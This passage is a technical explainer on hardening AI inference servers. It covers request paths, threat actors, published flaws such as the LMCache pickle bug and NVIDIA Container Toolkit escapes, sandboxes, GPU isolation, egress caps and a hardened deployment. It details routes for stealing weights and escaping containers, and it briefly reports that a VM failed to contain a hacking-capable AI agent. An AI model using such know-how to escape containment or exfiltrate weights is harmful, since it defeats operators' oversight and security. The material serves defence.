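# Sandboxing, minimal code and runtime integrity checks for AI serving systems

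## How a model is served and where the system can be attacked

An AI serving system is the software and hardware that loads a trained model and uses it to answer requests, whether for a chatbot, a coding assistant or an automated agent. Each system holds things worth stealing: the model's weights (the numbers learned in training), the text that users send, and the secret keys that open storage, cloud accounts and other services. To make the system harder to compromise, operators can confine its processes so that a break-in at one point does not spread, remove unneeded code so that attackers cannot exploit it, and check that the system is running the intended software and weights. How much each measure helps depends on which part of the system fails and who the attacker is.

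### The path of a request

A user's request to a chatbot travels over an encrypted connection to a gateway, a program that checks who sent it, enforces spending limits and chooses a model. Open-source gateways such as LiteLLM can pass requests on to many outside model providers, so they hold a paid access key for each. The gateway sends the request to an API server, which accepts it in a documented format and hands it to the inference engine, the program that loads the weights and computes outputs. Inference engines such as vLLM and SGLang ship with their own API server, tokenizer and scheduler, so on many installations everything after the gateway is one software package split over several processes.

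*A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes about ten components inside an inference engine. A request parser reads the prompt and its settings. The tokenizer splits the prompt into short pieces of text, called tokens, and replaces each with a number. The scheduler (the "job manager" in the paper's diagram) decides when each request runs, and usually batches many users' requests together because a GPU is inefficient when it processes only one. The engine then computes one token of the answer, appends it to the text, and computes the next. To use the GPU, the engine calls the chip maker's libraries, which call the GPU driver. Part of that driver runs with the privileges of the operating system's kernel.

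The engine keeps a key-value (KV) cache of intermediate results for all the text it has already processed, so that it doesn't repeat work at every token. If two requests begin with the same text, the later one can reuse the earlier one's entries. Large models also run across several GPUs or machines, with a communicator passing messages and cached data between them. Users don't see the cache or this traffic.

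On the way back, an output processor turns token numbers into text in the format the client asked for. If the model may use tools, a parser also searches the output for structured instructions, such as a call to a search program, and passes them on. This parser is part of the attack surface, which is all the code and interfaces an attacker could reach and misuse, because its input comes from the model, and anyone who can write part of the prompt (such as the author of the contract) has some influence over the model's output.

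### Where the secrets are readable

Standard encryption protects data on a disk or a network cable, but not during computation. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and the model developer Anthropic, starts from the fact that inference needs direct access to the inputs and weights and produces unencrypted outputs. The paper judged homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data, still far too immature for large AI models. In an ordinary installation, the secrets are therefore located roughly as follows.

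| Place | Weights | Prompts and answers | Secret keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | absent | plain text | model providers' keys, often cloud logins |
| API server, tokenizer, output parser | absent | plain text and token numbers | keys for checking clients |
| Engine process in main memory | readable while loading | token numbers | the login or key that unlocks the stored weights |
| GPU memory | readable as long as the model is in service | current tokens and KV cache | normally none |
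| Disks and logs | encrypted, if the operator chose to | whatever the operator logs | configuration files |

Token numbers don't keep text secret, since anyone with the tokenizer can convert them back. The gateway deserves more attention than it usually gets because, although it never handles the weights, it is exposed to the internet and accumulates keys to other systems.

### Owners and attackers

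In their white paper, Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish three parties. The model owner trained the model, or adapted someone else's with its own data, and wants to keep the weights secret. The user owns the prompts and the answers. The infrastructure provider supplies the machines, either as bare virtual machines on which the model owner builds a service or as a finished inference service like Amazon's Bedrock. One company can be both model owner and infrastructure provider. When the parties are separate, each wants to protect its secrets without having to trust the other two, so the white paper treats each party as a possible attacker of the others.

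Attackers also differ in where they start. A remote client can only send requests to the public interface, but that can be enough when the operator has not secured it. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports a scan by the cloud security firm Wiz of roughly 3,000 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet, of which 9.6% accepted a default master key or required no login. The researchers then looked for attacks more serious than stealing computing time, and found a way for a logged-in client to run code as root, with unrestricted administrator rights. The scan covered only publicly reachable gateways, so the 9.6% figure is weak evidence about large operators who keep theirs on private networks.

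Attackers can get malicious code into the system before it starts by supplying tampered software. *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (Markovic, 2026) reports that in October 2026, version 1.107.0 of the same gateway carried malware that stole cloud logins, developer secrets and AI keys. It reached users through PyPI, the standard public source of Python packages, and through Docker images. An operator who promptly installed this version would have been worse off than one who didn't update. Compromising the machines on which developers compile the software is equally effective, because code inserted there ships in what looks like the official product.

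An insider already has legitimate access. Suppose the weights are encrypted in cloud storage, and a key management service has a rule to release the key only to the inference server. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that someone with the cloud account's administrator login can add themselves to that rule, without exploiting any flaw in the encryption or the server. An outsider who steals the login can do the same, so "insider" here refers more to a person's access than to their motives.

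Someone with physical access can bypass the software and attack the hardware, for instance by chilling memory chips so that they keep their contents after the power goes off, or by altering a machine before it reaches the data centre. The most obvious potential attackers are the infrastructure provider's staff, so the user and the model owner have to trust people they have usually never met.

### The vocabulary of the defences

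The trusted computing base (TCB) is the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. On an ordinary server, the TCB includes the kernel, the drivers, every library in the engine's process and the tools that administrators use. A serious flaw in any of these can void the guarantee.

A program on the server must ask the kernel to do anything it cannot do itself, such as opening a file or a network connection. Each request is a system call. A sandbox is a boundary that limits which files, devices, network addresses and system functions the program can use. The kernel often enforces this boundary, which makes it part of the sandbox's trusted computing base (TCB).

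A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area whose memory the host's operating system and administrators cannot read. It protects the program from the machine, whereas a sandbox protects the machine from the program. A virtual machine that runs entirely inside a TEE is called a confidential virtual machine.

A remote attestation lets the user with the contract check that such an environment exists and runs the right software. As the software loads, the system computes a measurement, which is a cryptographic hash of the software or its configuration, and records it so that any later change will show. The hardware signs the recorded measurements to produce the attestation, which can be checked remotely. The user's program then compares the attested measurement with a reference value, the known-good measurement. All of this assumes that the root of trust, the component or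 key on which the other checks depend, is trustworthy. Here the root of trust is mainly the chip's signing key.

A matching hash proves only that the software is the same as some known version. Developers tie that version to readable source code with a reproducible build, a process that yields an identical binary for anyone who repeats it. They can also enter each release in a transparency log, a public, append-only record that nobody can rewrite unnoticed, so that a special version for one victim would leave a trace. Runtime integrity means that code, configuration and weights remain as approved while the system runs. A measurement taken at loading does not establish this, because the contents of memory can change afterwards.

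*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND, defines five security levels. The top two, SL4 and SL5, are for dangerous models whose weights must be protected from theft by attackers ranging from leading hacking organisations to the most capable states. According to a summary by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the report strongly recommends trusted execution environments (TEEs) for both levels where available, with protection against physical attack, weight keys that the TEE itself creates and stores, and audited, signed code.

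### Known weaknesses in serving software

The best broad survey of published flaws is *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026). The researchers searched GitHub's database of security advisories for terms such as "llm", "vllm" and "langchain" and collected 295 advisories from January 2025 to January 2026. These carry 99 different labels from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a general catalogue of types of software flaw. Code injection, where a program runs an attacker's text as code, is the most common, with 24 cases. Command injection and unsafe deserialization follow with 22 each. In command injection, the attacker's text ends up in a command to another program or the operating system. Deserialization turns a stream of bytes back into the objects a program works with, and it is unsafe when the bytes can make the program run code in the process.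 About a fifth of the advisories had no fix when the researchers gathered their data.

Shifat and colleagues found no weakness specific to language models, and most of the weaknesses they list would have been familiar to a security engineer in 2010 and have known remedies. But this finding does not rule out new kinds of attack. The catalogue describes faults in code, so a new way of attacking through the model would still be filed under an old label, and the researchers acknowledge that the labels do not record whether a model was involved. The collection also extends beyond serving software to agent frameworks and databases, and 35 of the 295 advisories concern packages with no real connection to language models.

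*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,888 flaws in 230 open-source AI components. Five researchers traced how an attack on each flaw would proceed and found 41 in which it had to pass through a model. In 20 of those 41, the model wrote code or an expression that another part of the program then executed. Three were in the parsing or dispatch of model output, including a flaw in vLLM's parser for tool calls. The reviewers left out doubtful cases, so 41 may be an undercount, but the true number would have to be many times higher before most of the flaws required an attack through the model. Because attacks that do go through the model often end in running code, operators have reason to treat its output with the same suspicion as any other outside input.

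*Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) looks for vulnerabilities that advisories have not yet recorded. Fuzzing means feeding a program many varied inputs and watching for failures. Conventional fuzzers vary one input at a time, which suits a file parser but not a server, where two harmless requests can cause a failure by arriving together. The paper's tool, GRIEF, therefore varies a whole timed script of requests. It changes when requests arrive, adds or removes cancellations and disconnections, and splices parts of different scripts together, preferring scripts that have put the scheduler or the KV cache under pressure. The simulated attacker is an ordinary client who sends only valid requests.

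Recognising a failure is harder, since a language model can answer the same prompt differently even when nothing is wrong. GRIEF replays a suspicious script under controlled conditions and finds the first position *p* at which the original output *y* and the replayed output *y′* differ. It computes Δ = L(*y′ₚ*) − L(*yₚ*), where L is the log-probability that the replay assigns to a token at that position. If the original token is among the most likely candidates and Δ is below a small threshold, the two tokens were nearly tied and GRIEF dismisses the case. A large Δ means the original token was improbable on a clean run, so something other than the prompt probably produced it.

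Zhao and colleagues ran eight-hour campaigns against vLLM and SGLang, using a very small model to save time. They report 15 potential vulnerabilities. The engines' developers have confirmed ten, and two have entries in the public CVE list of known flaws. The breakdown by type covers 13 of the 15: seven in which one request's data contaminated another's, four in which one client slowed down others, and two crashes.

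In the contamination cases, a victim's request picked up stale entries from the KV cache and received a fluent, well-formatted but wrong answer to a mathematics problem, and nothing raised an error. When the researchers changed the attacker's prompt to unrelated text, the corrupted answer was bit-for-bit identical, so the attacker could corrupt the answer but not control its content. In an interference test, a single client with one request in progress at a time raised the median wait for a first token from 12.1 milliseconds to 18.8 seconds. The higher median covers only the 16 victim requests that received a first token in 47 minutes, compared with 3,618 in the period before. Service returned to normal once the client stopped.

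Finding so many of these flaws in a few hours of testing on two engines suggests that there are more, though it doesn't show how many. A sandbox or a software integrity check would not catch an engine mixing up two users' cache entries, because the engine is running approved code inside its permitted boundary. Removing or disabling optional features could help when the flaw is in one of them, as with an SGLang crash that occurred only when several add-on sets of weights were in use at once.

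### The LMCache flaw of October 2026

LMCache is an open-source program that speeds up engines such as vLLM by storing KV-cache data for reuse. In one mode, the cache runs as a separate server, and the engine's worker processes connect to it through the messaging library ZeroMQ. On 7 October 2026, the security company JFrog disclosed that a sender could run their own code on this server with a single message. According to The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026), the flaw had been present since an October 2025 release and no fixed version existed. JFrog rated its severity 9.8 out of 10.

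That score depended on a combination of several design choices. The socket, the network endpoint on which the server listened, had no authentication, so any machine that could connect could send a message. One type of message arrived in pickle, a Python format that can carry code and run it during decoding. (Model files in pickle pose the same risk, which is why developers made weight formats that hold only data.) The server decoded the pickle data while still reading the message, before checking the message's type. In the project's official container images, the server process ran as root, so the attacker's code did too.

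Requiring a login on the socket would have kept outsiders out, though a compromised worker could still have attacked the cache. With a data-only message format, the malicious message would only have caused an error. Using an ordinary user account instead of root would not have prevented the break-in, but the attacker would have had fewer privileges and more work to do to reach the rest of the machine.

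By default the server listened only to its own machine, which limited the damage, and the score of 9.8 applies to servers that an operator has opened to a network. But shared caches are often meant to serve several machines. LMCache's own example for Kubernetes, a common system for running containers across many machines, listened on every network interface, so operators who copied it were exposed.

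The developers fixed the flaw quickly. OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026), a threat database entry dated 16 October, lists version 0.5.6 as fixed. The developers replaced pickle with a format that accepts only listed types of data, restricted the example installations to the local machine, and stopped running the containers as root. The entry does not mention a login for the socket. This may matter because a GitHub user has alleged, so far without confirmation from the maintainers, that strangers can also read different customers' cached data from LMCache.

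Many serving engines make the same mistake. They pass Python objects between processes, and ZeroMQ's Python library offers a function that receives and unpickles an object in one step. Cyberwarzone reports that researchers at Oligo Security found the unsafe code had been copied between projects, causing flaws in vLLM, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and others. CERT/CC describes two unsafe uses of pickle in SGLang, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14890* (2026) adds another in an SGLang backup component. OSV's *CVE-2026-63767* (2026) records the same pattern in KTransformers. To judge by VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization*, LMDeploy checked the type of the incoming object only after unpickling it.

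The usual defence is to treat the internal network as safe. vLLM's developers tell operators to keep internal traffic on a secured network, and operators should. But this works only if the software listens only on the interfaces the operator expects. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567* describes a PyTorch component, used by vLLM, that listened on every interface regardless of the address it was given. PyTorch's maintainers considered this intended behaviour, and vLLM's developers had to work around it.

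In the LMCache case, a tight sandbox would still have let the attacker in, but it would have confined the damage largely to the cache process and whatever that process could already reach. Removing the pickle decoder would have eliminated this route to running code. An integrity check at loading would have passed the vulnerable server as genuine, so only a check during operation would have had a chance of detecting the attacker's code.

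## Sandboxing the inference server

An attacker who runs code through a flaw like LMCache's gets everything the compromised process had: its user account, open files, network connections and ability to make system calls. A sandbox removes as much of this access as the process can do without. The weakest kind is a set of rules enforced by the host's kernel. A stronger kind puts a second kernel, running as an ordinary program, between the process and the host. The strongest kind runs the process in a virtual machine. All three are weaker when the process needs a GPU, as inference engines nearly always do.

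### Rules that the host kernel enforces

The easiest step is to run the server as an ordinary user instead of root. Linux also splits root's powers into several dozen capabilities, such as the right to load kernel modules, which an operator can withdraw one by one. Namespaces give the process its own view of the file tree, process list, network interfaces and user IDs, so "root" inside a namespace may be an unprivileged account outside it. A container created by Docker or Podman is an ordinary process with these settings applied.

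Seccomp and Landlock also limit what the process can do. Seccomp attaches a filter that the kernel runs at every system call. The filter allows or refuses the call based on its number and numeric arguments, but it can't read memory that an argument points to. Landlock lets a process permanently give up access to all files outside the directories it lists.

llamafile, a program that packs a model and an inference engine into one file, uses both on itself. According to Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Security*, its server can accept connections after startup but not open any, and it can't write files or start programs. It can still read any file its user account can read, because it doesn't know in advance which images or audio files a request will name. An optional flag uses Landlock to confine reading to the directories that hold the weights and a few other necessary files. On macOS, Windows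 and old Linux kernels the server logs that no sandbox is available and carries on, so an operator who never reads the log may believe in a sandbox that isn't there.

A ban on outgoing connections stops a compromised server from opening a connection to an attacker, but the server can still send data over connections it has accepted. An attacker who can connect to it could therefore collect the weights in a very long response. Mozilla.ai's developers call the ban the most valuable restriction, but they overstate its effect when they say it cuts off an attacker's ability to send anything out over the network.

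The weakness of all these rules is that the process still makes system calls to the host kernel that enforces them. gVisor's developers cite this weakness to explain why they took a different approach. *Goldilocks Isolation* (Moore and Zenla, 2025) lists seven container escapes from 2022 to 2024. One is Dirty Pipe, a kernel flaw that let an unprivileged user write to data that should have been read-only. A filter can't help much when the flaw is in a system call that ordinary programs need.

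### A second kernel in user space

gVisor is a sandbox from Google that intercepts a program's system calls and answers them itself. Its main part, the Sentry, reimplements much of the Linux kernel as an ordinary process written in Go, a language that rules out many memory errors. When a sandboxed server opens a file, the call goes to the Sentry. The Sentry asks a separate process, the Gofer, which manages the container's files and hands back access to that one file.

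gVisor's *Security Model* states that no system call passes directly to the host. The Sentry makes its own host calls for jobs such as timers and synchronisation, but a seccomp filter restricts them and, in the stricter settings, stops it from opening files or creating sockets. To escape to the host, an attacker therefore needs one flaw to take over the Sentry and another in the small part of the host kernel that the Sentry can reach.

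Besides memory and processor time, the sandbox can share files with its neighbours. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) points out that gVisor doesn't necessarily make private copies of files stored on the host, so two containers that read the same weights file may use the same copy in memory. This sharing can leak information through timing. gVisor's developers leave it to the host to defend against hardware side channels, which leak secrets through timing or other physical effects.

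*Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) measured how much host kernel code different sandboxes share. The researchers ran a memory-heavy program for 80 minutes and added a noisy neighbour every ten minutes, up to seven. The program slowed down in a plain container and in gVisor, where all the neighbours were competing for a lock in the host's memory allocator. It did not slow down in a Firecracker virtual machine, because the machine's own kernel allocated memory that the host had already assigned to it. The test is good evidence of how much host kernel code each sandbox shares with its neighbours, though it doesn't show that one sandbox can break into another.

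### A lightweight virtual machine

Kata Containers runs each container in its own small virtual machine. Firecracker is a program for running such machines, and *Mewz* (2024) attributes Firecracker's low overhead to how few hardware devices it emulates. In both cases, the server's system calls go to a guest kernel inside the virtual machine, and the host mostly receives requests to virtual devices such as a disk or network card. An attacker who takes over the guest kernel still has to break either the hypervisor, which keeps virtual machines apart, or the program that emulates those devices.

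That hypervisor is usually KVM, which is part of the Linux kernel, so Moore and Zenla count the whole host kernel in the trusted computing base (TCB) of Kata and Firecracker too. They work for Edera, which sells a competing sandbox, and they took their measurements on a single eight-core server. The figures below are averages of five runs on ordinary Linux.

| Sandbox | Time to start a container | Prime-number test, events per second |
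|---|---|---|
| Docker | 0.57 s | 368 |
| gVisor | 0.68 s | 367 |
| Kata Containers | 1.91 s | 367 |
| Firecracker | 2.42 s | 184 |

Moore and Zenla attribute Firecracker's slow result to the software that starts its containers, which made poor use of its four virtual processors, so the result is weak evidence about virtual machines in general. gVisor and Kata add almost no time to pure computation. The slowdown appears when a program makes many system calls. In a test of 10,000 requests to a small web server, the reported time was 15 milliseconds for Docker and 220 for gVisor, while Kata stayed close to Docker. Kata and Firecracker created processes faster than Docker did, but Kata was much slower than Docker at compiling the Linux kernel.

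An inference engine spends most of its time computing, so gVisor should mainly slow the API server. A two-second start matters little when the program must then load tens of gigabytes of weights. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found that an ordinary virtual machine slowed language models running on CPUs by 1.82–5.38% compared with bare metal. In *MaLV-OS* (2025), Bitchebe and Balmau gave virtual machines direct access to older V100 GPUs and found that training took 13% longer on average and 37% longer in the worst case, an image model that prepared a lot of data on the CPU. Text inference needs little such preparation, so its slowdown is probably closer to the lower figures, though none of these figures is for a language model on a GPU.

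*Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) ranks virtual machines as safer than gVisor because gVisor depends on the host's operating system. gVisor's developers reply that a virtual machine's code for emulating devices can be more complex than a simple system call and often runs without a sandbox. For a server without a GPU, which option is safer depends on which devices the operator turns on. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes a finding by the security firm Trail of Bits that an off-the-shelf virtual machine was not enough to contain an AI agent skilled at hacking.

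### What a GPU does to the boundary

A program controls an NVIDIA GPU by opening a few device files and making `ioctl` calls on them. `ioctl` is a single system call that carries a command number and, usually, a pointer to a block of parameters. Each kind of device has its own commands. The GPU driver, which runs inside the kernel, carries out the GPU's commands. *Deep-dive into the deployment of an on-premise low-privileged LLM server* (Senges, 2026) describes a server where the main driver module alone takes up about 16 MB.

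Seccomp works poorly with this design. According to gVisor's *Nvidia Driver Proxy* (2023), one of NVIDIA's commands gives access to a second set of commands, and the number that selects among them is in the parameter block, which the filter can't read. An operator can therefore only allow or forbid the first command as a whole, and CUDA, NVIDIA's software for general computing on GPUs, needs it.

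llamafile's developers gave up at this point. Their *Security* page states that "GPU mode gets no sandbox", and adds that this is the common case in production. None of llamafile's preset lists of permissions covers what GPU drivers need, so the server skips the sandbox altogether. NVIDIA claims the opposite for its own sandbox for AI agents, where Landlock, seccomp and the network rules all stay active when the user adds a GPU.

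A Linux system-call filter can allow GPU calls and refuse others, but it leaves the GPU driver exposed. llamafile instead turns off its sandbox when it runs on a GPU, which also removes useful restrictions such as the ban on outgoing connections. Anyone who runs it on a GPU should impose those restrictions from outside, for instance with a container.

gVisor takes a middle course with a component called nvproxy. gVisor's *GPU Support* and the 2023 design document describe how it handles a call:

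1. The program makes an `ioctl` call on one of the three kinds of device file that gVisor exposes.
2. The Sentry looks up the command in a list for the exact driver version in use, and refuses it if it isn't there.
3. The Sentry copies the parameter block into its own memory, along with anything the block points to, and replaces the program's pointers with its own.
4. It makes the call to the host's driver and copies the results back.

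By default, nvproxy allows only computing and basic utility functions. Graphics and video need a separate setting. The developers built the list of allowed commands by running many GPU programs and recording the commands they used, so the list reflects what software needs, not which commands are safe. gVisor blocks attacks on driver flaws in commands outside the list, but flaws in listed commands remain reachable. gVisor's developers tell users to keep the driver up to date with or without the sandbox. They call the overhead negligible but give no figure.

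A virtual machine usually gets its GPU through passthrough, in which the host detaches the GPU from its normal driver and hands the whole device to the guest through a Linux interface called VFIO. In the setup Red Hat described in May 2026 for running Kata on its OpenShift platform, the NVIDIA driver is part of the guest's startup files, so an attacker who exploits the driver gains control of the guest's kernel rather than the host's. This is the best argument for using a virtual machine instead of gVisor on a GPU server, because gVisor sends permitted calls to a driver in the host.

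Passthrough exposes the physical device instead, including its firmware and its direct read and write access to main memory. The host relies on a hardware unit called the IOMMU to restrict which memory the GPU can reach. Passthrough also generally prevents several virtual machines from sharing one GPU, which is expensive when a single virtual machine doesn't keep the GPU busy.

An IOMMU may not protect the host when the driver runs there. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) used an ordinary user's program with GPU access to gain root on a host whose IOMMU was on. They corrupted data that the driver trusted, using Rowhammer, a fault in which heavy use of one row of memory flips bits in neighbouring rows. They tested an RTX A6000 card with error-correcting memory (ECC) switched off, and found two cloud providers that offered A-series cards that way by default. Turning ECC on slows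 such cards by up to 10% and takes up about 6% of their memory. That seems worthwhile on a shared machine, although Rowhammer has bypassed some forms of error correction on CPUs. Lin and colleagues did not test the server GPUs that use a different type of memory, and knew of no demonstrated attack on those.

Dividing one GPU between customers can also leak information. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature splits a GPU into hardware partitions, which providers assign to separate containers. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) found that on the GH200, a combined CPU and GPU, the partitions still share the driver and a set of counters that track memory use. By measuring how long the system took to move memory, a program in one partition could identify the language model running in another with roughly 90% accuracy. It could also estimate the number of tokens processed, with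 an average error of about 4.6 tokens, but it did not recover the text.

NVIDIA told the researchers that it does not consider this a security issue, because the leak is coarse and untrusted customers don't share the link between CPU and GPU. Nazaraliyev and colleagues answer that their attack works without a shared link. They are right on the facts, but for most customers leaked prompt lengths are a much smaller worry than a driver flaw. Customers who can't accept the leak would do better to rent the whole GPU.

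### The tools that connect containers to GPUs

Before a container can use a GPU, a privileged program on the host has to put the device files and driver libraries inside it. On NVIDIA machines, this program is usually the NVIDIA Container Toolkit. Because the toolkit runs on the host during container setup, a flaw in it can defeat the container's restrictions before the server starts.

This has happened repeatedly. In September 2024 NVIDIA disclosed CVE-2024-0132, a race condition in its Container Toolkit. The toolkit checked something before using it, and a specially made container image could exploit the gap between the two steps to reach the host's files. Tenable's *NVIDIA Container Toolkit &lt; 1.16.2 Multiple Vulnerabilities* lists version 1.16.2 as the fix. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *High Severity Vulnerability in NVIDIA Container Toolkit* (2024) lists the GPU Operator,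 which installs the toolkit on Kubernetes clusters, as also affected up to version 24.6.1.

The fix was incomplete, according to Trend Micro's *Incomplete NVIDIA Patch to CVE-2024-0132 Exposes AI Infrastructure and Data*. The follow-up flaw, recorded in GCVE's *CVE-2025-23359* (2025), again let a crafted image reach the host's files. AhnLab's *Nvidia Product Security Update Advisory* lists toolkit 1.17.4 and GPU Operator 24.9.2 as the patched versions.

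In July 2025 NVIDIA disclosed two more vulnerabilities. According to Tenable's *NVIDIA Container Toolkit &lt; 1.17.8 Multiple Vulnerabilities (July 2025)*, the more severe one, CVE-2025-23266, was in the hooks, small programs that the toolkit runs while a container starts, and let an attacker run code with elevated permissions. AhnLab records that Toolkit 1.17.8 and GPU Operator 25.3.1 fix both. EGI, a federation of research computing centres, gave its sites a week to patch, apply a workaround or remove the software, according to its *NVIDIA Container Toolkit vulnerability* (2025). Another race condition followed in 2026, and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* lists versions up to 1.19.0 as affected and 1.19.1 as fixed.

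The 2024 flaw and its 2025 follow-up needed a malicious image, so they are most dangerous to a cloud provider that runs its customers' images and less dangerous to a company that builds its own. But the LiteLLM malware of October 2026 also spread in container images, so an image built in-house is only as safe as the software inside it. The toolkit belongs among the first things to patch, alongside the kernel and the GPU driver. Based on analysis of the flaw, Moore and Zenla count CVE-2024-0132 among the escapes that a separate guest kernel would have contained.

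### Splitting the server

Only the part of the server that runs the model needs the GPU. If request parsing, media decoding and output parsing run in separate processes, each of those can have a strict sandbox with no exception for a driver. A server divided this way has four parts:

- The front process reads requests, checks them and turns text into token numbers. It has network access but no GPU and no weights.
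- The media decoder turns images, audio and video into plain arrays of numbers. It needs neither a network nor stored files, and the operator can restart it after every job.
- The engine process holds the weights and the GPU. It accepts only token numbers, arrays and a few settings, and has no network connection of its own.
- The output parser turns token numbers back into text and looks for tool calls.

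Media decoders should run in their own process because they are large libraries, often written in C, that read complicated files supplied by strangers. The output parser should also run in its own process because attackers can influence its input through the model, as in some of the flaws that Ma and colleagues traced. An attacker who took over a separate parser could read and change the answers that pass through it, but would still have to break into the engine to reach the weights.

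Engines such as vLLM already run as several processes, but usually under one account in one container, so the separation gives little protection. Securing the messages between processes matters as much as isolating the processes. Messages should contain only data, never pickled objects, and the engine should check every length and range in them.

Little data crosses such a split. A prompt of 131,072 tokens takes about half a megabyte at four bytes per token, and an uncompressed one-megapixel image takes three megabytes. Metzger, Markettos and colleagues (2025) measured a much more demanding split, which isolates a GPU driver that runs outside the kernel. Isolating it with ordinary separate processes slowed computing tasks by up to 48.2%. Using CHERI, a processor design that can isolate pieces of code within one process, slowed them by 6% on average and 36.6% at worst. Splitting off the tokenizer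 should cause a far smaller slowdown, because the tokenizer exchanges data with the engine much less often.

A split does nothing to keep one user's tokens from another's, since they all meet inside the engine.

Operators can also separate downloading the model weights from serving them. Intel's *Security* page for its inference containers recommends that a short-lived container download the weights and then exit. Only that container holds the download token and can write to the weights directory, so the serving container can't alter weights that other servers will load.

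### Limits on outbound traffic

Model weights are large, so capping an inference server's outbound traffic makes them slow to copy out. One terabyte (8 × 10¹² bits) takes 800,000 seconds, or about 9.3 days, at 10 Mbit/s, and about 93 days at 1 Mbit/s. An operator who monitors the traffic therefore has days or weeks to notice a theft.

These estimates assume that the attacker copies the weights at full size. Reducing them from 16 bits each to 4 would cut the 9.3 days to 2.3, with some loss of quality. A smaller model also takes less time to copy, and the 59 GiB model on Senges's server would take about 14 hours at 10 Mbit/s. The cap also has to limit the combined traffic of all servers that hold the weights. If a hundred servers hold the same model and each may send 10 Mbit/s, an attacker who controls them all can copy a different hundredth of the weights from each and finish in a little over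 two hours instead of 9.3 days.

The cap can be low for a small service because text needs little bandwidth. Senges's server generated about 218 tokens per second for a single user, or roughly 7 kbit/s at four bytes per token, though streaming formats that wrap each token in its own message can multiply this many times. A cap of 1 Mbit/s may be enough for a small internal service. A large public service sends far more than 10 Mbit/s of legitimate answers, so an absolute cap would have to be too high to stop an attacker. Its operator could instead compare the volume of data leaving each server with the number of tokens that server was supposed to generate.

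The rate limit belongs on a device outside the server, since an attacker with root on the server could remove it there. It protects only large secrets. Nazaraliyev and colleagues used the shared memory counters as a hidden channel between two cooperating programs and sent about 8,500 bits per second. At that speed, one terabyte would take 30 years to send, but a 256-bit encryption key would take 0.03 seconds. To protect keys and prompts, operators have to restrict where data can go.

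### A hardened deployment, line by line

Senges's server shows how these measures fit together. He works for the French security company Synacktiv, which wanted a language model for confidential documents. The server runs the open model gpt-oss-120b with the inference engine llama.cpp, in a Podman container, on a GPU with 96 GB of memory. Each team is to have its own GPU. The main settings are these:

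| Setting | Effect |
|---|---|
| `--user 1000:1000` with `--userns=keep-id` | The server is an ordinary user inside the container and user 101000 outside, with fewer rights than the account that started it |
| `NoNewPrivileges=true` | The server can't gain rights by starting a privileged program |
| `--network none` | The container has no outside network; the server listens on a socket file |
| `/var/lib/models:/models:ro` | The server can read the weights but not change them |
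| `--device nvidia.com/gpu=0` | Only one GPU appears in the container |
| `--parallel 4` | Four separate cache slots, so that users don't share cached text |
| `--no-slots` | Turns off a monitoring page that used to reveal users' prompts |

The socket file replaces a network port, and ordinary file permissions control who can use it. The web server nginx sits in front of it and accepts 11 combinations of method and address, such as a POST to the chat address, and refuses everything else. nginx listens only on the local machine, so staff reach it through an SSH login. A profile for AppArmor, another Linux access-control system, repeats many of the file and device rules and logs every refusal.

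The build has no network access, which is stricter than an outbound allowlist. It can run this way because the whole model fits on one GPU and uses no outside tools. A server that needs a shared cache or a second machine should block all outgoing connections by default and allow only the specific addresses it needs.

llama.cpp reads weights from a data format and doesn't import Python from the model's repository. With vLLM, however, some models come with Python code that runs during loading. By default, Intel's containers allow this code only for models that need it. Setting `INFERENCE_TRUST_REMOTE_CODE=false` forbids it for all models and overrides every other setting. Models that depend on the code will then fail to load, which is the right outcome until someone has read it.

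Senges spent most of his effort on the GPU. By default any user on the machine could open the GPU's device files, so he restricted each GPU to the account that uses it. CUDA also needs a device called `nvidia-uvm`, which manages memory for all GPUs in the machine. Every team's container would have had to share that device, so he switched from CUDA to Vulkan, a graphics and computing interface that works without it. CUDA read prompts 8–9% faster than Vulkan at most lengths and 2% faster at the longest, but the two generated answers at almost the same speed. The better isolation is worth the slower prompt reading for any operator whose engine supports Vulkan.

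Senges's walkthrough turns off the loading of kernel modules, which attackers like to use to gain control of a system. But the command lasts only until the next restart, and the walkthrough restarts the machine a few steps later. To keep the protection, anyone copying the build would need to make the setting permanent and have it take effect after the GPU driver has loaded.

Senges chose containers over virtual machines because virtual machines would have been slower and harder to manage. He accepts that the containers share the host's kernel and one GPU control device, and that he could not inspect part of NVIDIA's Vulkan software because it is closed source. The build still uses the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, but through the newer Container Device Interface, which Tenable lists as unaffected by the 2024 flaw. Even so, an NVIDIA hook still runs whenever a container starts.

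The prompts are the secrets on this server, since gpt-oss-120b is free to download. They are small enough to be copied out in seconds over any usable connection, so their safety depends on the lack of network access, the short list of allowed addresses and the SSH login. The first version has no agents, document search or connections to other systems. Senges expects to add several of these, and each will need a way through the boundary.

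## Removing code from the serving stack

A sandbox limits what attackers can do once they control the inference server. Removing code can help keep them from gaining control, because they can't exploit a flaw in a library that isn't installed. A lot of code can be removed because the frameworks under most inference engines support training as well as inference, on many kinds of model and GPU, while a typical server runs one model on one type of GPU.

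Programmers call unneeded code bloat, and removing it debloating. Some bloat is dead code, which no input can reach. The rest is workload-specific bloat, which some users need but a given server does not, such as the gradient calculations used only in training. Developers can delete dead code once for all their users, but operators have to look for workload-specific bloat in each deployment and may misjudge what the server will need later.

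### Unused files in containers

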